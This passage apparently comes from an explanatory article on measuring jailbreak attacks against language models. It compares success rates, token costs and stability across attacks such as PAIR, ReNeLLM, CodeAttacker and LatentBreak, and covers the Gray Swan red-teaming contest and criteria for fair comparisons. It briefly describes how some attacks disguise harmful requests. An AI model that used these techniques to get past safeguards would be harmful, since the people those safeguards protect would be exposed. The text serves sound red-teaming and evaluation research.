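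Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks, not including GCG or AutoDAN, on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. Attacks with similar success rates could use very different numbers of tokens. The simple adaptive attack averaged 58% success and used about 444,000 tokens per request on Llama 3 8B. CodeAttacker, which puts the request into a fixed programming template, averaged 55% and used fewer than 900.

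They also ran each attack ten times on each of 12 questions to measure its stability. Most of the published scores match the standard deviation of ten yes-or-no results, so 0.49 means four or six successes in ten. PAIR averaged 0.31 and the simple adaptive attack 0.03. A single run of PAIR on a request can therefore give a misleading result. A low score doesn't mean an attack is strong, because an attack that always fails also scores zero.

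### Old targets and deployed systems

Llama 2 and Vicuna date from 2023 but remain common targets, partly because researchers want to compare their results with older ones. The table shows some of the success rates, in percent, that Xu and colleagues measured. ReNeLLM has a language model reword the request and then hides it inside an ordinary task.

| Attack | GPT-3.5 (2023) | Llama 3 8B (2024) | o1-mini (2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025) | Qwen3 235B (2025) |
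|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple adaptive attack | 95 | 97 | 0 | 5 | 95 |
| PAIR | 67.5 | 37 | 16.5 | 14 | 80 |
| GPTFuzzer | 92.5 | 23 | 9 | 1 | 56 |
| ReNeLLM | 83 | 66 | 68.5 | 79.5 | 81 |
| Average of all 13 | 59.2 | 41.6 | 16.8 | 23.2 | 61.8 |

A result on GPT-3.5 would have been a poor guide to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the simple adaptive attack was stronger than ReNeLLM on GPT-3.5 but far weaker on Claude. Xu and colleagues describe a qualitative leap in the robustness of recent models, yet Qwen3 was as easy to break as GPT-3.5. This suggests that the developer's safety work matters more than the release date. Newer models might also resist attacks because their training data included HarmBench, the source of the test requests, but the researchers concluded from two further experiments that this can't be the whole explanation.

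When Huang and colleagues reran 11 attacks on 12 Llama and GPT models with a stricter judge, success rates were generally lower for newer models in the same family. Several attacks also did far worse than in their original papers, often because the rewritten prompt had drifted from the original request. Small models sometimes looked safer than large ones only because they couldn't follow complicated jailbreak instructions.

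Another reason to test current models is that attacks can rank differently on them than on older ones. The LatentBreak paper reports that GCG easily beat LatentBreak on Llama 2. On gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI's open model from 2025, GCG never succeeded, while LatentBreak had a 10.7% success rate.

Commercial services also put filters around their models, and tests of these systems often measure effort instead of a percentage. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes a public contest in which people try to break models with their guardrails in place. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says that contestants broke some open Chinese models within minutes in the first contest in 2024. He says models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but skilled contestants could usually break them within about a day. According to Fredrikson, developers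 have since made their models substantially more robust. His assessment isn't neutral, because Gray Swan works for several of those developers, though two of the four leading models that FAR.AI tested in July 2026 also withstood its attacks.

Time and cost are easier to relate to a real threat than a benchmark success rate is. But they depend heavily on the testers' skill, and nobody can repeat a test exactly after the company changes its model or filters.

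### What a fair comparison requires

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend first stating precisely what the success rate should measure. Success on the first try and success within 90 tries are both reasonable measures, but a comparison has to use the same one for every attack. The requests must be ones that a model should refuse, and they must also be tried without a jailbreak, as many times as with one.

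A comparison of two attacks should use the same version of the target model, system prompt, filters, response length and sampling settings for both. It should also give them equal budgets, including the work of training an attacker or preparing a template, and tune the baseline as much as the new method. A judge that neither attack used during its search should score the responses, and people should then check samples of its positive and negative verdicts for each attack and target. Unstable methods such as PAIR need repeated runs, and a difference of a few percentage points means little with only 50 or 100 requests.

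Not every test needs to meet these conditions. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that red teaming can serve as an existence proof, which shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is. If a safeguard fails even once and the model gives out a usable plan for a biological weapon, the developer has to fix it, whatever the average success rate. The 17 responses that LatentBreak obtained from gpt-oss-20b could be such a proof if someone reads them and confirms that they are harmful, even though the attack failed on the other 142 requests.
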